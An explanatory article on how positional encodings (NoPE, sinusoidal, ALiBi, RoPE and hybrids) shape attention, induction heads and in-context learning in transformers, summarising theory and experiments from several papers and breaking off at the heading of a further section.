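# How positional encoding affects in-context learning and model behavior

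## How a language model is told the order of its words

Positional encoding is any method of giving a transformer information about the positions of the parts of its input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network architecture, for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses some version of it. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens by their content, regardless of their order, so designers have to supply order separately, which they do in several ways.

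The choice of positional encoding matters because a model that uses examples, documents or instructions in its prompt has to pick out the right earlier token, and which token is right often depends on its position.

### Attention and word order

In each layer, a component called an attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ describes what information would be useful there, the key at position $j$ describes what the token at $j$ has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The head then computes

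$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Each has $d$ coordinates, and dividing by the square root of $d$ keeps the scores in a manageable range. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, subtracting 1 from a score divides that token's unnormalized weight by about 2.7, and subtracting 10 divides it by about 22,000.

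A layer runs several heads in parallel, adds their outputs to each token's vector, and then applies a small feed-forward network to every token separately. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and interpretability researchers call it the residual stream.

The indices $i$ and $j$ in these formulas are only labels. Swapping two words in "dog bites man" swaps their output rows but leaves each word's output unchanged. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, where $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ is any reshuffling of its rows. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, so it adds no information about order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the argument by induction to a network of any depth, since each layer that receives shuffled vectors returns its outputs shuffled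 in the same way. Such a network cannot solve any task in which word order changes the right answer.

### What the causal mask supplies

That theorem leaves out the causal mask, which almost every model that generates text uses. The mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so that a model learning to predict the next token has no access to it. The software sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, and the softmax then gives token $j$ a weight of zero.

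The causal mask is enough for a model to distinguish word orders, provided the model has at least two layers. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains this with the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the head at the third position compares c with the same three tokens in both cases, and a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. A one-layer model therefore makes the same prediction after either sequence. But in the first sequence, a attends only to itself and b attends to both a and b, while in the second, b attends only to itself and a attends to both. The first layer therefore produces different vectors for a and b in the two sequences. The third position averages over these vectors in the second layer, so its output can differ too.

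Designers call a model that relies on this effect NoPE, short for "no positional encoding". Its attention score is $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ for $j \le i$, with no positional term added. Irie traces the discovery to experiments on 12-, 24- and 42-layer models that he and colleagues published in 2019. He complains, with some justification, that later papers kept presenting the discovery as new.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in their positional encoding. The NoPE model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors, 12.93 for sinusoidal ones and 12.51 for ALiBi (all three described below). They also trained a small classifier to predict a token's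 position from its vector in the NoPE model, which had never been given positions. The classifier did no better than chance at the first layer, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network did about as well as it did on the model with learned position vectors. When they shuffled the tokens before a given point, the NoPE model's average loss on the next token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using the order it had inferred.

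They conjecture that the mask lets the model count the visible tokens. If every input opens with the same marker, a head that spreads its weight evenly over $t$ visible tokens gives the marker a weight of $1/t$, which roughly indicates the current position. The control experiment supports this conjecture. Removing the encoding raised perplexity from about 4 to 147 in a model that has no mask and fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token.

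So a language model does not strictly need positional encoding, but explicit schemes affect how easily and how sharply an attention head can use position.

### Absolute encodings

An absolute encoding adds a vector $p_i$, one for each position, to the token's own vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues filled it with sines and cosines:

$$p_{i,\,2r} = \sin\!\left(i / 10000^{2r/d}\right), \qquad p_{i,\,2r+1} = \cos\!\left(i / 10000^{2r/d}\right),$$

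where $i$ is the position, $r$ numbers the coordinate pairs, and $d$ here is the width of the whole token vector. Each pair is like the hand of a clock. The first hand turns by one radian per token and distinguishes neighbors; the later hands turn more and more slowly and distinguish regions of the text. With eight coordinates, to take Li's small example, the four hands advance by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. A single hand repeats itself, but the combination of hands identifies a place over a long stretch.

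Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because moving $k$ places along the text rotates each sine-cosine pair by the same angle from any starting position. They hoped this would make it easy for a model to learn to attend "three tokens back". They also tried a table with one trainable vector per position and found almost no difference in translation quality. They kept the sinusoids because they hoped these would work on inputs longer than the training texts, whereas a table trained only up to position 1,024 has no vector for position 1,025.

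Both versions combine a token's position and content in one vector from the start. Every later layer can read the position from the residual stream, and attention heads can copy it from token to token, which matters for the circuits described below.

### ALiBi and the distance penalty

A relative encoding leaves the token vectors alone and makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. The T5 model of 2020, for example, learned a number for each range of distances and added it to the attention score. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaced the learned numbers with a straight line. Their scheme, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), is

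$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j),$$

where the slope $m$ is a constant that differs from head to head. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Press and colleagues fixed them before training; when they let the model learn its own slopes, it coped less well with long inputs.

The slopes give the heads very different ranges. Consider a token 100 places back. The steepest head subtracts 100/2 = 50 from its score, which multiplies the unnormalized weight by $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. No realistic match in content makes up for that, so the token has effectively no influence in this head. A little beyond distance 200, the factor falls below the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The shallowest head subtracts only 100/256, about 0.39, from the score of the token 100 places back, which multiplies the weight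 by 0.68. The penalty halves a token's weight every 1.4 places in the steepest head and every 177 places in the shallowest, so only the shallow heads can carry information over long distances.

### RoPE and rotation

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the scheme that most open models came to adopt, rotary position embedding or RoPE. It splits each query and each key into pairs of coordinates, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If pair $r$ turns by $g_r$ radians per token, the query at position $i$ turns by $i\,g_r$ and the key at position $j$ by $j\,g_r$. Their dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles, so the absolute positions cancel and the distance remains. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

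$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{d/2} \big\|q_i^{(r)}\big\|\,\big\|k_j^{(r)}\big\| \cos\!\big(\varphi_r - (i-j)\,g_r\big), \qquad g_r = 10000^{-2(r-1)/d}.$$

Here $\varphi_r$ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. It depends on the content of the tokens and the learned matrices.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. The fastest turns one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, so a shift of one position changes its contribution greatly. The slowest turns roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes about 63,000 tokens to complete a circle. Over 1,000 tokens it turns a tenth of a radian, and two arrows that started in line lose only half a percent of their match. Fast pairs are therefore good for marking position, while slow pairs are good for matching content mostly regardless of position, although they too drift out of line over a long enough input.

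Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found this division between fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They measured the length of the arrows in each pair, since a short arrow can contribute little to the score. In every layer, the slow pairs had the long arrows. The fast pairs had long arrows in only a few heads, mostly in the first and last layers. Two of these heads, both in the first layer, attended by position alone, one to the current token and the other to the previous token.

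With RoPE, attention can rise or fall with distance, depending on the query and key, though many descriptions say it falls steadily. That idea goes back to Su and colleagues, who listed decaying dependency between distant tokens among the scheme's advantages. If all the angles $\varphi_r$ are zero, every cosine starts at its maximum, and the sum tends to shrink as the distance grows because the pairs fall out of phase. But if $\varphi_r$ is one radian in the fastest pair, that pair contributes most at distance 1 rather than at distance 0. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also show that when queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

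RoPE does make attention decay with distance in a restricted case. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a decay for coordinates that rotate slowly, with attention bounded above and below by terms of the form $e^{-c\,(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is the angle per token and $c$ is a constant. With $\theta$ at 1/10,000, the exponent at distance 1,000 is only $-0.01c$, and the paper notes that the effect is much weaker than that of a linear penalty. It seems that ALiBi imposes a preference for recent tokens, whereas with RoPE the distances a head favors are learned in training.

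Unlike the absolute encodings, RoPE is applied in every layer. It rotates queries and keys but not values, so the information a head copies from one token to another contains no explicit position information. The same is true of ALiBi.

### Mixed designs and the models that use them

If slow pairs serve mainly to match content, rotating them may do more harm than good. Barbero and colleagues tested this with a variant called p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. They trained models of 2 billion parameters from scratch on two datasets. On Wikipedia text, keeping three quarters of the rotations gave a perplexity of 4.441, against 4.463 for full RoPE and 4.859 for NoPE. On the second dataset, which consisted of instruction-following tasks, p-RoPE and full RoPE were practically tied. The gain is small, but rotating the slowest pairs evidently did not help.

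Hybrid encodings apply the same idea to whole layers. Many recent models alternate local and global layers. In local layers, sliding-window attention limits each token to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while in global layers each token can attend to everything before it. A common hybrid uses RoPE in the local layers, where exact distance is useful, and no positional encoding in the global ones. Cohere's Command R7B has three local layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens, for every global layer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model architectures, describes similar local-global layouts in Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, see a wider trend away from uniform RoPE. Llama 4 and MAI-Thinking-1 continue that trend. The paper also reports that hybrids retrieve information from the prompt differently.

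The table shows how well-known models encode position. The entries for Gemma, SmolLM3 and Command R7B come from Enouen and Galhotra, and the others come from Li's survey. Li wrote the survey alone with help from an AI coding agent, but it draws on technical reports and published configuration files up to August 2026.

| Model | Year | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 | 2019, 2020 | Learned absolute vectors |
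| T5 | 2020 | Learned bias for each range of distances |
| BLOOM | 2022 | ALiBi |
| LLaMA, Llama 2 | 2023 | RoPE |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | RoPE, base raised from 10,000 to 500,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | RoPE in all layers, half of them local |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | RoPE on part of each query and key, nothing on the rest |
| Command R7B | 2024 | Hybrid: RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global ones |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | RoPE, base 1,000,000 |
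| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Hybrid: RoPE throughout, base 10,000 in local layers and 1,000,000 in global ones |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | Hybrid: RoPE, with NoPE in every fourth layer |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Hybrid: RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global ones |
| Qwen3.6 | 2026 | RoPE on part of the coordinates in full-attention layers, alternating with linear-attention layers |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | RoPE on 64 coordinates, nothing on 192 |
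| Kimi K3 | 2026 | No explicit encoding in any layer |

The base in the table is the constant set to 10,000 in the RoPE formula. Raising it makes the slow pairs rotate even more slowly, so they cover longer distances.

Kimi K3 uses NoPE in all its attention layers, but it combines them with a second type of layer, Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text and gradually lets older material fade. Those layers are inherently sensitive to order, so the model gets information about order from more than the causal mask. It is therefore weak evidence of how a pure NoPE transformer would perform at that size.

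Two models that both "use RoPE" may still differ in the base, the share of coordinates they rotate and the length of their training texts, and Li rightly warns against treating the name as a full description. The developers of some prominent models, including GPT-4 and Qwen3.8-Max, have not published the encoding. Outside researchers can study the effects of encoding only where they can inspect a model or train one themselves.

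### In-context learning and the induction circuit

A language model uses in-weights learning when it answers from what training stored in its parameters, as when it names the capital of France. It uses in-context learning when it answers from examples or facts in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt defines three made-up words and asks what the second one means, the model can only get the answer from the prompt. Position matters mostly for in-context learning, because the answer is then at a particular place in the input.

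Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is to put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and see whether the model solves the next one. The other, broader measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses context well should improve as it gets more of it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) preferred this measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

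The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models. Suppose token A is at position 10, token B is at position 11, and A appears again at position 60. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers to make B the likely continuation.

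The first is a previous-token head. At position 11 it attends to position 10 and copies the identity of A into B's vector, which now contains, in effect, "B, preceded by A". This is the step that needs positional information, because the head has to select A by its position immediately before B rather than by its content.

The second, in a later layer, is the induction head. At position 60, its query encodes "A", and the key at each position encodes the preceding token. The key at position 11 matches, so the head attends there, reads B and raises the probability that B comes next. This step compares content with content, so in principle it works at any distance. Because the rule is the same whatever A and B are, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by feeding the model a random string of tokens twice and checking whether a head attends to the right position and raises the probability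 of the right token.

The schemes differ in how well they support the first step. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single RoPE head can place nearly all its weight on the previous token, essentially by using the one-radian offset described above, and that a NoPE head cannot do so for every input. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens, which produce identical keys, so a head without a positional term must weight them equally. ALiBi falls in between. Its penalty is zero for the current token and $m$ for the one before, so distance alone always ranks the current token first, and the previous token can outrank it only if the content scores favor it by more than $m$. A deep NoPE model can still assemble some version of the step across several layers, as the results of Haviv and colleagues suggest it must.

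Absolute encodings allow a different route, which a set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls pointer arithmetic. One head finds the earlier A by its content and copies A's position vector, "10", to the current token. A second head rotates that vector forward by one step and attends to position 11. This requires position vectors that a head can copy as values. RoPE leaves positions out of the values, so according to the exercises, models with RoPE have to use the previous-token route instead. A RoPE model might still infer positions from the causal mask, but Haviv and colleagues found that such inferred positions become vaguer further into the text, which makes them a poor basis for moving exactly one step.

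Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning appears suddenly. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed neither change.

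Timing alone proves little, so they intervened. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each key became a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

with $\sigma(\alpha)$ a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts separately for each head. The blend builds in the positional step of the circuit and leaves only the matching to learn. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In another experiment they removed individual heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads.

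The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments at full scale and as few as 15 snapshots per training run. They acknowledge that the sudden change might instead be when a model learns to chain heads in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter", so copying favors the wrong name, and models predicted "Potter" there worse after the sudden change than before it.

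### From encoding to behavior

The claim that positional encoding affects how safely a model behaves depends on three steps. First, the encoding has to change the mechanism that training produces, as RoPE does when it rules out pointer arithmetic. Second, the changed mechanism has to alter how the model uses its context, such as which of two conflicting passages it follows or whether it still finds an instruction 50,000 tokens back. Third, that difference has to affect something people care about. This might be a behavioral disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or putting the system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation) above the user's wishes. It might also be only a measured score, if an evaluation happens to place the decisive text where one model attends well and another does not.

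Any link can fail while the others hold. Haviv and colleagues' models had different encodings but nearly equal perplexity, so a difference in mechanism can have almost no effect on average performance. Observing that two models differ in both encoding and behavior also doesn't show that the encoding caused the difference in behavior. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 differ in their encodings, but also in their data, size and safety training, and any of these could explain why one refuses a request that the other fulfills.

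## What theory says about learning induction heads

A transformer that can represent an induction head may still learn it slowly, or learn one that works only in the early part of the input. Theorists study this in transformers small enough that they can calculate how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce prediction error, changes each weight matrix. Their clearest result is about the previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one. With absolute encoding, the model has to learn this rule separately at every position, whereas with relative encoding it can learn the rule once and apply it everywhere.

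### A toy language with trigger tokens

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built an artificial language that requires both in-weights and in-context learning. Most of each sequence follows the character-pair frequencies in a small file of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters. A few characters act as triggers. In each new sequence, every trigger is assigned a random output character that follows it throughout. If "a" is a trigger, "k" might follow every "a" in one sequence and "m" in the next. A model can't predict the output the first time a trigger appears, but it can get it right from then on by looking back at what followed the trigger before.

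A two-layer transformer learned the induction circuit and predicted these repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and with 95% accuracy when they changed from sequence to sequence. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To make the mathematics tractable, Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model. They gave each layer a single head, froze the token and position vectors at random values, and trained little besides the three matrices that make up the circuit.

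### Weight matrices as memories

They read each of these matrices as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad u_i^{\top} W v_j \approx \alpha_{ij}.$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $u_i$ and $v_j$, and multiplying the matrix by both vectors recovers it. This works only if different vectors are nearly orthogonal, because otherwise the other links also contribute to the result. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues used 128 coordinates, for which the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.09, compared with 1 for a unit vector with itself.

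An induction head then amounts to three memories. The first-layer matrix links each position to the one before it. The second-layer matrix links a trigger to the "preceded by this trigger" mark that the first layer leaves on the next token. The output matrix links each character the head reads to a prediction of the same character. With absolute position vectors $p_t$, the first memory is

$$W_1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_{t-1}\, p_t^{\top},$$

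so a sequence of 256 characters needs 255 separate links to express one rule.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, kept the language and changed the encoding. In their relative scheme, the key of a token $k$ places back contains the token's own vector plus a fixed random vector $r_{-k}$, and the query contains no position at all. The first memory now links the offset "one back" to each character $v$ that might be doing the looking:

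$$W_1 = \sum_{v} r_{-1}\, w_v^{\top}.$$

That takes 65 links, one per character, however long the sequence is.

### What one gradient step teaches

Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, one per matrix, are enough to learn the induction-head circuit if training starts with the output matrix and works back toward the input. The proof assumes that all characters in the text are equally likely and that a single trigger appears exactly twice, the second time at the end of the sequence.

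At the start, attention is uniform, so the second-layer head outputs an average of the whole sequence. That average predicts badly but always contains the right answer, and the first step trains the output matrix to predict whatever the head attends to. The second step relies on the first layer's uniform attention, which gives each position an equal mix of the tokens up to that point. A trigger at position 9 makes up a tenth of the mix at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100. Its share is largest around its first appearance, where the output character is, so the second-layer matrix learns to match the trigger there. The third step trains the first layer to attend from the output character to the trigger just before it.

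For absolute encoding, the strength of the resulting link is

$$p_{t-1}^{\top} W_1\, p_t \;\approx\; \frac{c}{t}\left[P(t_q = t-1)\Big(1-\frac1t\Big) + O\Big(\frac1V\Big)\right],$$

where $t_q$ is the position of the trigger's first appearance, $V$ is the number of characters and $c$ does not depend on $t$. The factor $1/t$ arises because the untrained head at position $t$ spreads its attention over $t$ tokens. Raising the score of one of them changes the head's output by an amount proportional to $1/t$, and the gradient shrinks accordingly. Other things equal, the link at position 100 is about ten times weaker than the link at position 10.

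Wang and Sato repeat the calculation for their relative encoding and find, up to smaller terms,

$$r_{-1}^{\top} W_1\, w_v \;\propto\; \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{P(t_q=t-1)}{t}.$$

The factor $1/t$ still appears, but inside a sum over all positions. Every position adds to the same link, so what the model learns early in a sequence also applies late in it. The link's strength doesn't depend on the position or the character.

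The head gives the previous token a constant score, but the softmax dilutes its attention weight as the input grows, so Wang and Sato's conclusion that the head will always attend to that token with consistent strength is too strong. If the previous token has score $s$ and the other $t-1$ tokens have score 0, its weight is $e^s/(e^s+t-1)$. With $s=1$, that is 23% at position 10 and 2.7% at position 100. Reaching 90% requires a score of 4.4 at position 10, 6.8 at position 100 and 11.4 at position 10,000. Because the required score grows slowly, a strong relative head can keep most of its attention on the previous token even in a very long input. After one step of training with absolute positional encoding, by contrast, the score falls as the required score rises.

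The absolute scheme does better in one case, when the current token is a character that never appeared in training. In the relative scheme, that character's query matches no stored link, so the head does not favor the previous token. The absolute memory links positions to positions regardless of character, so the head still attends to the previous token. Even then, the whole circuit would probably fail, because the second-layer and output matrices also store their links character by character. The exception is also specific to this relative encoding. ALiBi, for example, applies the same distance penalty to familiar and unfamiliar tokens.

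### Ordinary training and the limits of the theorem

The contrast also appears when the matrices train together over many steps. After 1,000 steps on sequences of 256 characters, Wang and Sato found over 90% of the desired links in the relative model's first layer, while the absolute model lacked most of the links beyond position 128. Bietti and colleagues had seen the same lag in their model, which learned positions below 64 much faster than later ones.

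Wang and Sato also trained both models on 128 characters and tested them on 256. The table gives the accuracy on repeated outputs and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the first layer attends to the previous token. The right-hand columns cover the whole sequence, including the easier first half.

| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 | Previous-token score, first 128 | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token score, all 256 |
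|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 0.55 | 79.3% | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 0.95 | 89.7% | 0.93 |

The absolute model's accuracy fell far less than its previous-token score, probably because most triggers first appear early in the sequence, where the head still works, and one such example is enough to answer later queries. The worst case is a trigger that first appears late.

These experiments don't show how much of the lag comes from the factor $1/t$, because the formula also contains $P(t_q=t-1)$, and late first appearances are rare for common characters. If characters were independent, one that makes up 5% of the text would first appear at position 100 about a hundred times less often than at position 10. Bietti and colleagues attribute the slow learning of late positions to this scarcity of examples. Relative encoding helps with either cause because it pools examples across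 positions.

A single gradient step is also weak evidence about the result of long training. The gradient at early positions shrinks once the model predicts well there, and predictions at late positions may then become as good. GPT-3 used learned absolute position vectors and was good at in-context learning, so the handicap can't have prevented such learning at that scale.

The assumption of near-orthogonal position vectors matters even more, because it makes every position unrelated to its neighbors. With sinusoidal vectors, moving back one step is the same rotation at every position, so a single matrix can express "previous token" for all of them, and what the model learns at position 10 should partly transfer to position 11. The $1/t$ result therefore applies best to a table of unrelated position vectors and cannot be used to rank the encodings used in practice. Absolute encoding outperforms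 RoPE in some small models trained from scratch.

### When the prompt contains two answers

Wang and Sato also ask what their relative model predicts when the prompt contains conflicting examples. Suppose a trigger is followed by $v_1$ at position $t_1$ and later by $v_2$ at position $t_2$, then appears again. Each candidate appears only once, and training contained neither pair, so the model can only use the prompt to choose between them.

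They give each stored link a strength of 1. At position $t_1$, the first-layer head gives the trigger just before it an unnormalized weight of $e$ and every other token a weight of 1, so the trigger's share is $e/(t_1+e-1)$. At position $t_2$, the trigger has already appeared twice, once directly before and once further back, and its share is $(1+e)/(t_2+e-1)$. The second layer favors the position with the larger share. Setting the second share above the first and solving for $t_2$ gives

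$$t_2 \;<\; \frac{1+e}{e}\,t_1 + \frac{e-1}{e} \;\approx\; 1.37\,t_1 + 0.63 .$$

When $t_1 = 10$, the later candidate has the larger share only up to position 14, where it gets 0.237 and the earlier one gets 0.232. At position 15, its share falls to 0.222. When $t_1 = 100$, the limit is position 137. A model whose encoding treats all positions alike can therefore still favor the earlier of two answers, because a later token spreads its attention over more predecessors. Other theorists derive favored positions from the causal mask more generally.

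This preference disappears when the links are strong. If both layers concentrate nearly all their attention on the right tokens, the score of a candidate $v$ after trigger $q$ becomes, leaving aside a small correction for the first token,

$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where $\pi(v\mid q)$ is the probability learned in training, $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ followed $q$ in the prompt, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the prompt. Position has dropped out, and frequency decides.

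The formula also describes the competition between in-context and in-weights learning. Suppose $\tau = 10$, and a familiar continuation has a training probability of 0.1 while a new one has a probability of 0.0001. The logarithms of these probabilities are about $-2.3$ and $-9.2$. If the prompt always continues with the new word, that word scores 0.8 and beats the familiar one. If the prompt splits evenly between two such new words, each scores $-4.2$, and the familiar continuation wins even though it never appears in the prompt. Wang and Sato saw this pattern in a small model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. Over 1,000 prompts with two conflicting continuations, the more frequent one usually won, and answers from training were more common when the two were equally frequent.

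### An induction head without positional encoding

Wang and Sato prove by construction that the causal mask lets a NoPE model build the same circuit with one extra layer. The first layer counts positions much as Haviv and colleagues conjectured. One of its heads spreads attention evenly, so at position $t$ it gives the start token a weight of $1/t$. The feed-forward network then turns $1/t$ into $t$ and writes it into the current token's vector.

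In the second layer, every query is the constant 1 and the key at position $i$ is $C\cdot i$, where $C$ is a large number. The score $C\cdot i$ rises with position, so the head puts nearly all its weight on the last unmasked token. Wang and Sato assume a strict mask that hides the current token, so the last unmasked token is the previous one. With $C=5$, the previous token receives over 99% of the attention. The third layer is an ordinary induction head.

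The strict mask is convenient but not necessary. If the first layer also writes $i^2$, a head can compute $2(t-1)\,i - i^2$, which peaks at $i=t-1$ even when the current token is visible. The construction also doesn't contradict the proof by Barbero and colleagues about single NoPE heads, because the first layer has already given repeated tokens different keys.

Precision is a more serious obstacle, because the model has to distinguish $1/t$ from $1/(t+1)$. These differ by 0.009 at position 10 but by only 0.000001 at position 1,000. This fits the finding by Haviv and colleagues that inferred positions become vaguer further into the text. The proof also gives no reason to expect training to find these weights.

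### Why longer contexts delay the circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, calculate how long an induction head takes to form. Their model receives $N$ item-label pairs, followed by one of the items, and has to produce that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorize them.

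Unlike a standard transformer, the model appends each layer's output to the token's vector instead of adding it, uses a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and has no feed-forward networks. If the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, only 19 combinations of weights change during training. For vectors with 64 coordinates, that is 19 out of 114,688 dimensions. In experiments, three of the 19 accounted for the induction head: one for finding the item that belongs to a label, one for matching the query to that item, and one for copying the label to the output.

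Muşat and colleagues prove that when only these three are free to change, they always emerge in the same order. Copying comes first, after a time proportional to $N$, because the untrained model averages over the context and the right label makes up roughly $1/N$ of the average. Matching comes second and takes a time of order $N^2$, because two rounds of averaging weaken its signal and leave a gradient of order $1/N^2$. The link from label to item comes last, soon after matching. The total time grows as $N^2$, and since the context holds $2N+1$ entries, doubling its length makes the total time about four times as long.

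Bietti and colleagues assumed the same order, from output back to input, when they trained one matrix at a time. Here the order follows from a model that learns all three parts at once, which makes it more credible. However, the proof of the quadratic law requires exactly orthogonal inputs and a query that always refers to the last pair.

The result also does not compare encodings. Each pair has its own random position vector, and the label carries a transformed copy of it, so the vectors show which item belongs to which label but not where the pair is in the context. Muşat and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that an encoding that shortens the effective context might speed up learning, but they do not test this.

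### How RoPE produces heads with a fixed offset

None of these models uses RoPE. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues come closer to current practice in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They study heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back from every position in the text. In a grid of attention weights, such a head's largest weights form a diagonal line, or slash. A previous-token head is a slash head with an offset of 1.

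In open language models, they find two conditions behind the pattern. First, a slash head's queries are nearly the same for all tokens, and so are its keys. Second, the fast and medium-speed RoPE pairs contribute far more to the score than the slow ones.

The RoPE formula shows why this works. If all queries are alike and all keys are alike, each angle $\varphi_r$ is constant, so only distance can change the score. Attention then peaks at the distance where the rotations cancel these angles.

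In a simple example, one pair turns by 1 radian per token and another by 0.1. They start at angles of 1 and 0.1 radians, and each contributes at most 20 points to the attention score. Both reach their maximum at distance 1. With the fast pair alone, the score at distance 7 would be only 0.8 points lower, because the pair has turned almost full circle. The slower pair widens the gap to 4.3 points, which makes the attention weight at distance 1 about 70 times larger than at distance 7. At distance 64 both pairs are nearly back at their maximum, so a real head needs more pairs with other speeds. Very slow pairs would not help, because they hardly change from one token to the next.

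Cheng and colleagues also find that slash heads keep their pattern on prompts unlike the training data, because their queries are nearly identical and the pattern does not depend on recognizing the query token. These RoPE heads therefore probably do not share the weakness of Wang and Sato's relative encoding on unfamiliar tokens.

Their theoretical analysis shows that, in a shallow transformer, the two conditions are sufficient for slash heads to emerge during training. But it assumes these conditions, so it does not explain why training makes the queries and keys so alike.

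### What position adds when the vocabulary is fixed

Induction heads copy, but in-context learning can also mean that the prompt selects a function, which the model applies to a new input $x$. Here positional encoding affects what a model can represent at all, even with a single layer. Suppose the prompt contains $n_v$ copies of each word $v$ from a vocabulary of $V$ words, followed by $x$. Without positional encoding, the attention output is

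$$f(x) = \frac{e^{a_0(x)}u_0(x) + \sum_{v=1}^{V} n_v\, e^{a_v(x)}\,u_v}{e^{a_0(x)} + \sum_{v=1}^{V} n_v\, e^{a_v(x)}},$$

where $a_v(x)$ is the score that $x$ gives to word $v$, $u_v$ is that word's value, and the terms with subscript 0 belong to $x$ itself.

Once training has fixed the weights, the prompt controls only the counts $n_v$. With a vocabulary of two words, "red blue blue red" and "red red blue blue" select the same function, and every prompt amounts to a choice of two numbers. Neither two adjustable numbers nor any other fixed number of them is enough to approximate every continuous function of $x$. Longer prompts do not help because they only change the counts.

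Positional encoding removes this obstacle by giving the same word a different score at each position, and with absolute encoding also a different value. Each added position can then contribute new functions to the sum, so the range of functions a prompt can select grows with its length. How far it grows depends on the encoding. An encoding that repeated every ten tokens, for example, would soon stop adding new functions. The obstacle is also specific to a single layer. With two layers and a causal mask, word order changes the second layer's input vectors, as in Irie's example of (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), so the counts no longer determine the output.

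## What theory says about favored positions

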